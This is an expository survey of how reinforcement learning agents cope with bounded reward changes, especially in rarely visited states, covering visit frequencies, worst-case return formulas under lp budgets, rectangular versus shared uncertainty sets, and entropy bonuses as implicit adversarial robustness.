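# Robustness of reinforcement learning agents to reward changes in rarely visited states

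## Rewards, visit frequencies and three tests of robustness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward is a number that a designer attaches to situations, for example one point for standing on the goal square of a maze and zero elsewhere. The agent's behaviour after training depends heavily on these numbers, which can be wrong or go out of date. The designer may have estimated them from a small sample of human judgements, or the loading bay may move after a warehouse robot has finished training. Research on reward robustness studies how well an agent trained on one reward function performs under another. Reward changes in rarely visited states are difficult to handle because the agent has little experience there and may not detect the change.

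*Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) uses a self-driving car as an example. The car could end up at a different destination if its training ignores uncertainty about the reward. If training instead guards against the worst error in each state separately, the car could become too cautious to approach its goal.

### Return as visits times reward

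The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward r(s) for each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Rewards often depend on the action as well, but *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) points out that the state can include the previous action, so rewards can be defined on states alone without loss of generality.

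Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying them by 1 − γ makes them sum to 1. The visit frequency of a state, which the literature calls its occupancy measure, is then the discounted share of time that a policy spends there:

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Discounting can make a state look rarer than it is. With γ = 0.9, a state that the agent enters at step 10 and never leaves has a visit frequency of 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35, although the agent spends all but its first ten steps there. The effect is often mild. In a machine-replacement problem from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the machine works 66.7% of the time in the long run under the best policy. The discounted frequency is 69.0%, because the process starts with a working machine.

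Return, the quantity that the agent maximises, is the expected discounted reward on the same scale. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, give the short proof that it equals visit frequency times reward, summed over the states:

return = (1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ)]

= (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ P(sₜ = s) r(s)

= Σₛ d(s) r(s)

The second line writes the expected reward at each step as a sum over the states the agent might be in. The third swaps the order of the two sums, which is valid because rewards are bounded and discounted, and the coefficient of r(s) is then d(s). Some papers, including Gadot and colleagues', omit the factor 1 − γ, so their returns are 1/(1 − γ) times as large.

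A policy's behavior affects its return only through how often it visits each state, d(s). If the reward in each state changes by Δ(s), the return of a fixed policy changes by Σ d(s)Δ(s), so each state's change is weighted by how often the policy visits that state.

### Limits on the size of a change

Any claim of robustness needs a limit on how much the reward may change. For a change of (0.4, −0.2, 0.2, −0.1) across four states, the ℓ1 measure is the sum of the absolute values, 0.9. The ℓ2 measure is the square root of the summed squares, 0.5, and the ℓ∞ measure is the largest absolute value, 0.4. A budget of ε allows every change whose chosen measure is at most ε.

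| Limit | Size of the change above | Most that one state can change | Largest total, 4 states | Largest total, 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.9 | ε | ε | ε |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | ε | 2ε | 100ε |
| ℓ∞ | 0.4 | ε | 4ε | 10,000ε |

All three limits let the reward in a single state change by the full ε, but they allow different total changes across states. Under ℓ∞, every state's reward can change by ε at once, so the maximum total grows with the number of states. Under ℓ2, it grows with the square root of that number. Lowering the ℓ∞ limit to ε/4 would hold the total for four states to ε, but then no state's reward could change by more than ε/4. Only the ℓ1 limit holds the total to ε for any number of states and still allows the whole change to occur in one state.

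The uncertainty set consists of all the changed rewards within the limit. Gadot and colleagues build theirs around the nominal reward, the one used in training, with a single limit for all states together. More commonly, each state has its own limit, which makes the computation easier but allows the rewards in all states to take their worst values at once. With the shared limit, they derive a formula for the worst-case return, the lowest that a policy can get under any reward in the set.

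Goal relocation, which moves reward from one state to another, fits the ℓ1 model best. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze with a randomly placed goal as a case where the total change in reward is limited but can occur anywhere.

### Four states and two policies

Suppose there are four states and the nominal reward is (1, 0, 0, 0). The policy "home" has visit frequencies (0.70, 0.20, 0.09, 0.01), and the policy "far" has (0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.60). Under the nominal reward, home earns 0.70 and far earns 0.10, so ordinary training produces home.

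The agent may also mix home and far. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) defines a mixture as a policy that draws one of its components at the start of a run and follows it throughout, so its visit frequencies are the average of the components'. An even mixture of home and far has visit frequencies (0.40, 0.15, 0.145, 0.305). A policy that randomises separately in each state can always reproduce a mixture's frequencies without the initial draw. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out the more general result that the achievable visit frequencies are exactly the averages of those of deterministic policies. Return is linear in visit frequencies, so no mixture can beat its best component on a known reward. If the agent can only follow home, far or a mixture of the two, its best attainable return under any reward is the larger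 of home's and far's.

| Reward | ℓ1 change | Home's return | Far's return | Change in home's return | Home's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 | +0.01 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, −1) | 1 | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.01 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.60 | −0.69 | 0.59 |
| (1, 0, 0, 2) | 2 | 0.72 | 1.30 | +0.02 | 0.58 |

The simplest test of robustness is how much return a fixed policy loses. Adding 1 to the reward in state 4, or subtracting 1 from it, changes the home policy's return by 0.01 and the far policy's by 0.60. By this test, a policy is safe from a reward change in a state if it avoids that state, and broad exploration makes it more vulnerable. Relocating the goal lowers the home policy's return by 0.69, because it loses 0.70 in state 1, where it spends most of its time, and gains only 0.01 from the new reward in the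 rarely visited state.

A different test is regret, the best return attainable under a reward minus the policy's return. After the relocation, home earns 0.01 and far earns 0.60, so home's regret is 0.59. The two tests can give very different results, as the last row of the table shows. Raising state 4's reward to 2 and leaving state 1 alone slightly increases home's return, but home's regret is 0.58. A reward change in a rarely visited state can therefore hardly lower a fixed policy's return, but it can leave that policy far short of the best attainable return. The even mixture hedges, with a regret of 0.30 under the nominal reward and 0.295 after the relocation. The larger of these is close to the smallest maximum regret achievable for that pair of rewards. Minimizing the maximum regret is the minimax-regret criterion used in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*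 (Regan and Boutilier, 2012).

Relearning concerns how much experience the agent needs to do well again once the reward has changed and training resumes. An agent that never enters state 4 cannot discover from its own experience that reward has appeared there. After a goal relocation, it would notice that state 1 no longer gives reward, and a learning algorithm might respond by trying other actions. If only state 4's reward changes, rising to 2, the agent's experience stays the same and gives it no reason to explore. Home does enter state 4, but rarely. If each step had an independent 1% chance of landing there, a run of 100 steps would miss it 37% of the time.

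Low regret before relearning and fast relearning are separate properties. A policy may have high regret at first and still adapt quickly, because the agent already knows the way to state 4 and needs only to see the reward there. Eysenbach and colleagues combine the two properties in one score by adding the regret left after adaptation to a penalty for moving away from the initial visit frequencies. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ d_new(s) ln(d_new(s)/d_old(s)). For moving all the way to far, it is 2.35 from home, 0.29 from the even mixture, and infinite from a policy that never entered state 4. They acknowledge that this is an idealised account of learning, which treats the adaptation step as exact and leaves out how the agent collects its data. An experiment on relearning must also count steps of experience, which this score does not do.

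### Two kinds of entropy

Much of the work on broad exploration relies on entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities p it equals −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one outcome is certain and ln n when n outcomes are equally likely. Policy entropy applies this formula to the choice of action within each state, while state entropy applies it to the visit frequencies d(s). Either can serve as a bonus in training, so that the agent maximises return plus α times the entropy. The entropy weight α sets how much randomness or coverage matters relative to reward.

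Random actions do not necessarily lead to wide coverage of states. Suppose an agent in a corridor has two actions at every cell, one that moves it forward and one that sends it back to the start. An agent that picks between them at random has the highest possible policy entropy, but it completes ten forward moves in a row only once in 1,024 attempts on average. Ashlag and colleagues describe the typical effect of a policy-entropy bonus as noise along a single dominant path, whereas a state-entropy bonus encourages the agent to spread its visits over several good paths. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) measures policy entropy and state entropy separately. Its claims for a new method, ReMAC, concern the randomness of the policy. A separate check of state entropy, on 50,500 visited states per training seed, found no consistent improvement over SAC, a standard algorithm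 with a policy-entropy bonus.

High state entropy does not guarantee wandering either. Home has a state entropy of 0.83, far has 1.09, and the even mixture has 1.29, close to the maximum of ln 4 = 1.39. Yet a mixture that chooses between the two with a single coin toss at the start behaves in each run exactly like home or exactly like far. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an extreme example with three states, in which every policy that maximises state entropy picks a state at random and stays there. Coverage is even across many runs, but within one run the agent sees little beyond that state, which makes relearning harder if it has only that run to learn from.

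In some environments, though, the two entropies are linked. *SEMDICE* (2025) gives a three-state example where each of the two actions in the middle state rules out visiting a different neighbour, so only a random choice there can maximise state entropy.

### Exploring in training and wandering afterwards

"The agent explores" can mean that it tried many things while learning, or that its final policy still visits many states. Practitioners commonly separate the two by training a noisy policy and then switching off the noise for deployment. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) analyses this practice, and *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the analysis to problems with constraints. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) notes that no principle requires an agent to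 gather its data with the policy it is training to earn reward, so the exploring policy and the final one may be unrelated.

Exploration during training can prepare an agent for states it would otherwise rarely visit. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a 5×5 grid, always starting from one corner, and then tested them from another corner with the goal in the same place. One group explored by taking an occasional random action. The other favoured actions it had seldom tried in each state. Both soon reached the best possible return from the training corner. From the new corner, the group that took random actions did worse and varied more, while the other group reliably found the best route because it had learned what to do on squares that its usual path never crossed. However, the experiment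 changed only the starting position, not the reward. Had the goal moved, what the agent had learned would have led it to the old square.

Only the final policy's visit frequencies affect return loss and regret. If an agent explores the whole environment during training and then settles on home, the table's numbers for home still apply, and the exploration can help only with relearning, through any data, value estimates or environment model the agent has kept. An exploration bonus that remains until the end of training can change the final policy. Ashlag and colleagues start training with a high entropy weight and gradually lower it to a value above zero, so their agents keep some incentive to spread their visits. In the four-state example, the agent still settles on pure home if the state-entropy weight is below about 0.23. A weight of 0.5 leads it to mix in about 14% of far, which cuts its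 nominal return from 0.70 to 0.62 and raises its visit frequency for state 4 from 0.01 to 0.09. After the goal moves to state 4, that agent earns 0.09, which is 0.51 less than far earns.

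## The worst that a bounded reward change can do to a fixed policy

For a frozen policy in an unchanged environment, the most harmful reward change Δ is the one that minimises Σ d(s)Δ(s) while keeping the size of Δ within ε. Gadot and colleagues solve this problem exactly for a family of limits on that size.

### From Hölder's inequality to a formula

The family consists of the ℓp limits, which measure a change by ‖Δ‖p = (Σ |Δ(s)|ᵖ)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the ℓ1 and ℓ2 measures, and letting p grow without limit gives ℓ∞. Every p has a partner q that satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. So ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are partners, and ℓ2 is its own partner. Hölder's inequality, a standard result, bounds a weighted sum by the product of two such sizes:

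|Σ d(s)Δ(s)| ≤ ‖Δ‖p ‖d‖q

For p = 1, this holds because no weight d(s) exceeds the largest one, so the weighted sum cannot exceed the largest weight times the total change.

Since ‖Δ‖p is at most ε, no allowed change can lower the return by more than ε‖d‖q. Some allowed change does lower it by exactly that much. Hölder's inequality becomes an equality when |Δ(s)|ᵖ is proportional to d(s)^q, and the sum is as negative as possible when every Δ(s) is zero or below. Scaling the change to use the full budget gives

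Δ(s) = −ε (d(s)/‖d‖q)^(q−1)

Because (q − 1)p = q, the p-th powers of these changes add up to εᵖ, so the change fits the budget. Its effect on the return is −ε Σ d(s)^q / ‖d‖q^(q−1), which simplifies to −ε‖d‖q. Therefore

worst-case return = Σ d(s)r(s) − ε‖d‖q

The penalty depends on which states the agent visits, not on the nominal reward. Gadot and colleagues define rewards on state-action pairs, and the formula has the same form in that case.

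The table applies the formula to the policies home and far, and to their even mixture, with ε = 1.

| Limit | Worst change | Loss | Home | Far | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | −ε in the most visited state | ε × largest d(s) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| ℓ2 | −ε d(s)/‖d‖2 in each state | ε√(Σ d(s)²) | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| ℓ∞ | −ε in every state | ε | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If several states tie for most visited, any split of the ℓ1 budget among them causes the same loss. For home, the worst ℓ2 change is roughly (−0.95, −0.27, −0.12, −0.01), so even under ℓ2 the reward in the rare state 4 barely changes.

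### What spreading visits buys

Under an ℓ1 bound, the worst reward change for a fixed policy falls entirely on its most visited state. A cut of 70 in state 4 would cause home the same loss as a cut of 1 in state 1. The worst-case loss depends on coverage only through the highest visit frequency, so a policy with visit frequencies (0.70, 0.30, 0, 0) has the same ℓ1 loss as home even though it never enters half the states.

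Lowering the peak visit frequency can greatly reduce the worst-case loss. If an agent spread its visits evenly over 10,000 states, the worst reward change with a budget of 1 would lower its expected reward by 0.0001 under ℓ1 and 0.01 under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞ the loss would still be 1, because the budget allows the reward to be cut by 1 in every state.

Spreading visits more evenly usually lowers the nominal return. Consider mixtures of home and far, with nominal reward (1, 0, 0, 0) and an ℓ1 limit of ε on the reward change. Each unit of visit frequency moved out of state 1 lowers the nominal return by 1 and reduces the worst-case loss by ε. Pure home therefore has the best worst-case return when ε is below 1. When ε is above 1, the best mixture is 58% far, which visits states 1 and 4 equally often, with frequency 0.352 each. Under an ℓ2 limit, mixing improves the worst-case return once ε exceeds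 about 1.04, and the best share of far grows gradually, reaching roughly 25% at ε = 1.5. Under an ℓ∞ limit, mixing never improves the worst-case return.

In this example, the ℓ1-robust agent does not hedge until the budget is large enough to cancel the entire goal reward, partly because the alternative earns so little. If state 4 had a reward of 0.9 before any change, far would earn nearly as much as home, and hedging would be worthwhile from a budget of about 0.115.

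Moving the goal from state 1 to state 4 is a change of ℓ1 size 2. It lowers home's return by 0.69, about half of the 1.40 that the formula gives as home's worst loss at that budget. The worst change uses the full budget on state 1, turning a reward of 1 into a penalty of 1, whereas relocation uses half the budget to remove that reward and half to create a new one at state 4. An agent that prepares for the worst change at ε = 2 chooses the 58% mixture, which guarantees a return of only −0.35. After the relocation, the mixture earns 0.35 and home earns 0.01, but the mixture's nominal return is also 0.35, half of home's 0.70.

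The formula says nothing about regret, because the worst change never adds reward anywhere.

An unweighted limit also treats a unit of change as equally plausible in familiar and unfamiliar states. A designer may well be less sure about rewards in states that the agent hardly ever visits. Gadot and colleagues extend the formula to weighted limits, which can represent this difference. With the ℓ1 limit Σ w(s)|Δ(s)| ≤ ε, the loss becomes ε times the largest value of d(s)/w(s). If states 1 to 3 have weight 1, the worst change for home is in state 4 once that state's weight drops below 1/70. A weight of zero would allow unlimited change there, and the worst-case return of every policy that ever enters the state would be minus infinity. Whether rare states are safe thus depends on both how rarely the agent visits them and what the designer believes about the errors there.

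The derivation also assumes that the changed reward stays the same for the whole run. Gadot and colleagues remark that a robust agent can also handle rewards that vary over time within the set, but the formula does not cover that case. For example, suppose an agent alternates between two states and, with discounting close to 1, spends about half its time in each. It loses about 0.5ε under a fixed ℓ1 change, but would lose the full ε if the change followed it from state to state while staying within the budget at each step.

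### One shared budget or a limit for each state

An uncertainty set is "rectangular" if each state's reward can vary independently of the others. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) gives a test for this, stated for uncertain transition probabilities. A set passes if mixing the entries of any two members state by state always gives another member, and sets that fail are "coupled". A shared ℓ1 budget of 1 fails because it allows the changes (−1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, −1) but not their combination (−1, 0, 0, −1), which has ℓ1 size 2.

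Rectangular sets are popular because they suit the Bellman recursion, the standard way to compute how good each state is. The recursion sets a state's value to the reward there plus γ times the average value of the next states, and repeats this until the numbers settle. A robust version uses the worst allowed reward at every update:

v(s) ← min over allowed r of [r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) v(s′)]

The update for state s involves only r(s), so the minimisation can use the entire budget on that reward, then use it all again in the update for the next state. Gadot and colleagues prove that the recursion converges to the values for the smallest rectangular set containing the true set. When rewards depend only on the state, the smallest rectangular set containing any ℓp ball of radius ε is the ℓ∞ ball of the same radius.

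With ε = 1, the recursion therefore gives a loss of 1 for home, where the true ℓ1 loss is 0.70, and a loss of 1 for even visits over 10,000 states, where the true loss is 0.0001. This pessimism does not lead to a more robust choice of policy. Every policy loses the same ε, so the recursion selects the same policy as ordinary training.

Volume is one measure of how much larger the rectangular set is. In *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out that the fraction of a box filled by the ball inside it shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Most of the box lies near its corners, where every coordinate is extreme at once. Their argument is about uncertain transition probabilities, but the geometry is the same for rewards. An ℓ1 ball fills 1/24 of its box with four states, and less than one three-millionth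 with ten.

In practice, uncertainties in different parts of a model are often coupled. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives two examples for transition probabilities. In a joint confidence region around a statistical estimate, a large error in one entry leaves less room for errors in the others. In other models, a few hidden factors, such as a patient's genetic background, affect many states together. Errors in a reward model fitted to human judgements would also be coupled, because each of its parameters influences the reward in many states.

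Separate limits for each state make sense when the errors are unrelated, and they affect behaviour differently. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, analyse the case where each state has its own ball of possible rewards for the actions there. The same duality argument, applied within one state, gives a penalty of ε(s)‖π(s)‖, where ε(s) is that state's limit and π(s) is the list of action probabilities. The loss over a whole run is the average of these penalties, weighted by how often each state is visited.

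An agent can reduce this loss by avoiding states with a large limit, as home largely avoids state 4, or by randomising its actions. Under ℓ2, choosing evenly among four actions halves the loss compared with always choosing the same one, even for an agent that never leaves a single state. Spreading visits across more states does not in itself reduce the loss when each state has a separate limit, but it does under a shared budget. An agent that randomises evenly over four actions and visits 100 states evenly has an ℓ2 loss of 0.05ε under a shared budget, compared with 0.5ε under equal separate limits of ε.

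In return, separate limits allow faster evaluation. On a 5×5 grid with limits on both rewards and transition probabilities, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds using penalties. The usual robust method, which solves a minimisation problem at each update, took 54.8 seconds, and ordinary non-robust evaluation took 0.008 seconds.

Coupling the states does not always lead to a formula as simple as the norm penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) couples them through a correlation constraint on the reward function, and the resulting robust problem has to be solved or approximated directly.

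### Memory does not help, and the order of play does not matter

Even without the Bellman recursion, reward uncertainty is far easier to handle than coupled uncertainty about transitions, because return is linear in the reward. With coupled transition uncertainty, the best robust policy may need to remember its history, and even evaluating a given policy is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists.

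For any policy that uses its history, there is a stationary policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, that earns the same return under every reward, including the worst one. Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the original policy spends in state s choosing action a, and let d(s) be the sum of d(s, a) over all actions. A stationary policy that chooses a in state s with probability d(s, a)/d(s) has the same visit frequencies as the original, so its return is the same under every reward.

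The policy with the best worst-case reward may have to randomise. Grand-Clément describes a single state with two actions, where either the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Always choosing the same action guarantees an average reward of only 0, while tossing a coin at every step guarantees 0.5.

An agent that could see its rewards would do much better here. It could choose its first action at random, observe the reward, and then keep or switch its action, for a scaled return of 0.95 with γ = 0.9. This does not contradict the proof, because histories in the standard model contain states and actions but no rewards. The advantage disappears once the set also includes every average of its members, because the changed reward can then be 0.5 for both actions, which leaves the agent nothing useful to observe. Grand-Clément shows that seeing rewards gives no worst-case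 advantage for any convex and compact set, and ℓp balls are both. An agent that adapts quickly may therefore do far better under most of the changed rewards, but its worst-case guarantee cannot exceed that of the best frozen policy.

One policy is best from every starting state when the reward is known, but the best policy can depend on the starting state when states share a budget for reward changes. This is because the worst reward then depends on where the run is likely to go. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément, the best choice in one state is a safe action if the run always starts there, and a coin toss if the run is equally likely to start in either state.

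The linearity also settles whether it matters who moves first. In the robust problem, the agent commits to a policy and then the worst reward follows. One could imagine the reverse, where the worst reward comes first and the agent responds with the best policy for it. Moving second usually helps. But return is linear in the visit frequencies when the reward is fixed, and linear in the reward when the visit frequencies are fixed. Both sets of options are convex and compact, so the minimax theorem applies and the two orders give the same value:

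max over policies of min over rewards = min over rewards of max over policies

The robust policy is therefore also an ordinary optimal policy for one particular reward. In the home–far example with an ℓ1 budget of 1.5, that reward is about (−0.25, 0, 0, −0.25). Under it, home, far and all their mixtures earn −0.176, which is exactly what the 58% mixture guarantees across all rewards in the set. Knowing this reward is not enough to find the robust policy, because home does equally well under it but guarantees only −0.35.

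Here the change lowers the reward in state 4 because the robust agent visits that state often. The worst change for home alone leaves that reward unchanged.

### Finding the robust policy

To train an agent against a shared budget, Gadot and colleagues use policy gradient, which improves a policy by small steps in the direction that raises its return. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute the visit frequencies of the current policy by repeated substitution in d ← (1 − γ)μ + γdP, where μ is the distribution over starting states and P holds the policy's transition probabilities.
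2. Subtract ε(d/‖d‖q)^(q−1) from the nominal reward to get the current worst case.
3. Evaluate each action under this fixed reward with the ordinary Bellman recursion.
4. Shift the policy towards the better actions, and start again.

The recursion is safe in the third step because the reward no longer changes from one update to the next. The agent can't jump straight to the best action in every state, because a new policy has new visit frequencies and hence a new worst reward. For a small step, we can hold the worst reward fixed while computing the gradient because, by the envelope theorem, the change in that reward has no first-order effect on the worst-case return.

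For p strictly between 1 and infinity, the method converges to the best worst-case return. After k steps the shortfall is at most a constant divided by k, so halving the error takes about twice as many steps, the same rate as ordinary policy gradient. For uncertain transitions, Gadot and colleagues quote a bound in which the number of steps grows with the inverse fourth power of the error, so halving the error would take sixteen times as many. The constant can be large because it grows with the number of states and actions. The analysis also assumes that a run has some chance of starting in every state, which is not true of many practical tasks. For large problems, Gadot and colleagues offer a version that learns the visit frequencies from samples, but they only sketch a proof that it converges.

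The proof does not cover ℓ1, the limit that best fits goal relocation. The norm formula still holds for ℓ1, but the penalty depends on the largest visit frequency, so it has a kink wherever two states tie for the highest frequency. At the tie, the worst change switches from one state to the other. In the home–far example, the robust optimum for any budget above 1 is at such a kink, the 58% mixture, so the method has to converge to a point where the penalty is not smooth. Gadot and colleagues expect that the convergence rate may be worse for ℓ1 and leave the analysis to later work.

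Choosing p just above 1 partly solves the problem. At p = 1.1, home's loss is still 0.70 to two decimal places, and when visits are spread evenly over 10,000 states, the loss is about 0.00023ε, compared with 0.0001ε under ℓ1. But the bound on how sharply the penalty can bend contains the factor q − 1, which equals 1/(p − 1) and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

When the environment's transition probabilities are known and the problem is small enough, the exact ℓ1 case needs no gradient. Grand-Clément shows that any set of rewards with flat sides, which includes the ℓ1 ball, turns the robust problem into a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves reliably. By the norm formula, it amounts to this:

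maximise Σ d(s)r(s) − εm, subject to d(s) ≤ m for every state

where d ranges over the achievable visit frequencies. The extra variable m is the height of the peak. The gap in the theory therefore concerns learning by gradient, and in particular agents that must learn from samples.

### Every concave objective has its own worst-case reward

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a more general result that covers every concave objective F(d) of the visit frequencies d, subject to a mild continuity condition. An objective is concave if its value at the average of any two sets of visit frequencies is at least the average of its values at those two sets. Ordinary return is concave, as is return minus a norm penalty or plus an entropy bonus.

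The argument starts by giving every changed reward r′ a price:

C(r′) = max over d of [F(d) − Σ d(s)r′(s)]

Here d ranges over all vectors, achievable or not. Rearranging the definition gives a floor under the return of any policy, for any changed reward:

Σ d(s)r′(s) ≥ F(d) − C(r′)

A concave function is the lower envelope of its tangent planes, so F(d) equals the smallest value of Σ d(s)r′(s) + C(r′) over all r′. Maximising over policies and then swapping maximum and minimum gives Husain and colleagues' main theorem:

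max over policies of F(d) = min over r′ of [best return under r′ + C(r′)]

They also show that the policy that maximises F is optimal for the reward that attains this minimum. Where F is smooth, that reward is the gradient of F at the solution. For return minus ε‖d‖2, the gradient is r − εd/‖d‖2, which is the worst-case ℓ2 reward from the table above. Here the penalty for changing the reward is zero inside the ball and infinite outside it, so the hard budget is a special case of the general result.

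The claim that a policy is optimal for some adversarial reward is weak on its own, because every policy is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere. The adversary's penalty for each reward change is more useful to know, because it determines the policy's guaranteed minimum return under that change. A designer who adds a concave bonus for other reasons gets some robustness to reward changes, but has to calculate the penalty to learn whether that robustness covers the changes that matter.

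Derman and colleagues object that penalties on visit frequencies rule out the Bellman recursion, and that it is unclear how they relate to the usual penalties on action choice. Losing the recursion is a real drawback, but it happens with any shared budget, and the policy-gradient method shows that training is possible without the recursion. The second objection is relevant to entropy bonuses, because the common ones act on the choice of action and not on where the agent goes.

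## Proofs that entropy bonuses protect against reward changes

Husain and colleagues proved that training with an entropy bonus corresponds to preparing for some worst-case reward. The proofs below show which reward changes each bonus protects against. Policy entropy and state entropy give very different protection against changes that affect whole states.

In the formulas, the cut c is the nominal reward minus the changed reward, so a negative cut raises the reward. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and π(s, a) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The adversary is an imaginary opponent who picks the allowed reward that is worst for the agent's policy.

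### Policy entropy as a worst case

Training with a policy-entropy bonus is known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain its robustness with an old fact about entropy. Suppose an agent draws actions with probabilities p and receives −ln q(a) for action a, where q is any distribution over the actions. Its average payoff, −Σ p ln q, is never below the entropy of p, and equals it when q = p. Entropy is therefore the lowest average payoff that any q can produce. Applied in every state, with an entropy weight of 1, this gives

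return + average policy entropy = min over q of Σ d(s)π(s, a)[r(s, a) − ln q(s, a)]

The right-hand side is a worst-case return. The uncertainty set contains the reward r − ln q for every policy q, and the agent's return is lowest when q = π.

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the result with a single state and two actions, which have rewards of 2 and 1. The best policy with the entropy bonus takes the first action 73% of the time, for a return of 1.73 and an entropy of 0.58. The worst reward function in the set gives 2.31 for either action, which is the sum of that return and entropy, so no other policy would get a higher return under it.

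An agent trained this way solves a two-player game without simulating the opponent. On ten random problems with five actions each, it converged to the best worst-case return. Fictitious play, a standard method in which each player responds to the other's average past play, came close to that return only when it was also given the rewards of actions it had not taken.

In a follow-up, Eysenbach and Levine, in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, give the adversary a budget. In terms of visit frequencies, the new limit is

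Σ d(s) ln Σₐ exp(c(s, a)) ≤ ε

In the earlier set, the logarithm is zero in every state. The new limit restricts only its average over the states the policy visits, so the uncertainty set depends on the policy, and the adversary can look at where the agent goes before choosing the reward. The paper's theorem is that the worst-case return equals return plus entropy for some positive ε. But the algebra gives equality at ε = 0, and each unit increase in ε lowers the worst-case return by one.

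One of their examples has a preferred action and a quadratic penalty for departing from it. The adversary shifts the preferred action and halves the weight of the penalty. The largest shift in the set grows roughly with the square root of the budget. The guarantee therefore covers some errors about which action is best, provided the penalty for departing from it also shrinks.

### The disagreement about stronger bonuses

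In the two-action example, the "worst-case" return of 2.31 is higher than the best nominal reward, 2, because −ln q is never negative and the set therefore contains only rewards at least as high as the nominal one. The set excludes the nominal reward itself, and Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover it.

The problem gets worse as the entropy weight α increases. With zero budget, the limit in each state becomes α ln Σₐ exp(c/α) ≤ 0. If the cut c is the same for two actions, the limit only allows changes that raise the reward by at least α ln 2, which is 0.69 at α = 1 and 6.9 at α = 10. According to an appendix to the follow-up, stronger regularisation may make a policy less robust.

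Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, trace this conclusion to a missing constant. Instead of rewarding entropy, they penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from a reference policy π₀. If π₀ picks every action equally often, the divergence is ln A minus the policy entropy. The two objectives then differ by α ln A, which is the same for every policy, so they lead to the same behaviour. But the limit on reward changes becomes

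Σₐ π₀(s, a) exp(c(s, a)/α) ≤ 1

A cut of zero now satisfies the limit, and the set of allowed cuts grows as α rises. The worst cut is α ln(π(s, a)/π₀(s, a)), which is positive for actions the policy takes more often than the reference does and negative for actions it takes less often. In the two-action example at α = 1, the adversary cuts 0.38 from the first action's reward and adds 0.62 to the second's, leaving both at 1.62, which is the earlier 2.31 minus ln 2.

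Brekelmans and colleagues have the better account. Both calculations are valid for their own sets of rewards, but a set that excludes the nominal reward and everything below it is a poor model of reward error. The correction changes the description of what the agent is protected against but doesn't change how the agent behaves.

A larger set can come with a lower guaranteed return. At α = 10, the agent takes the better action only 52% of the time, and its guarantee falls from 1.62 to 1.51. Brekelmans and colleagues show the same trade-off in a grid where a pill gives a reward of 5 and stepping in water gives a reward of −1. With a strong bonus, the worst-case reward next to the pill lowers the value of stepping towards it and raises the value of stepping towards the water. The adversary can change the rewards much less when the bonus is weak, and the policy is nearly deterministic.

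### Changes that affect a whole state

When a goal moves, the reward in a state changes by the same amount for every action. Putting a cut c(s) that ignores the action into the budgeted limit, with the constant restored, simplifies it to

Σ d(s)c(s) ≤ ε

The left-hand side is the return the policy loses. So for these changes, the theorem guarantees only that a policy loses at most ε under any change that reduces its return by at most ε, which is true of any policy, with or without entropy.

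The limit also covers different changes for different policies. With ε = 0.1, a cut of 10 in state 4 is in the set for the policy home, which loses 0.1, but not in the set for the policy far, which loses 6. Moving the goal from state 1 to state 4 is in far's set, because far gains from it, but not in home's, because home loses 0.69. An agent that compares the two guarantees is therefore comparing protection against different risks.

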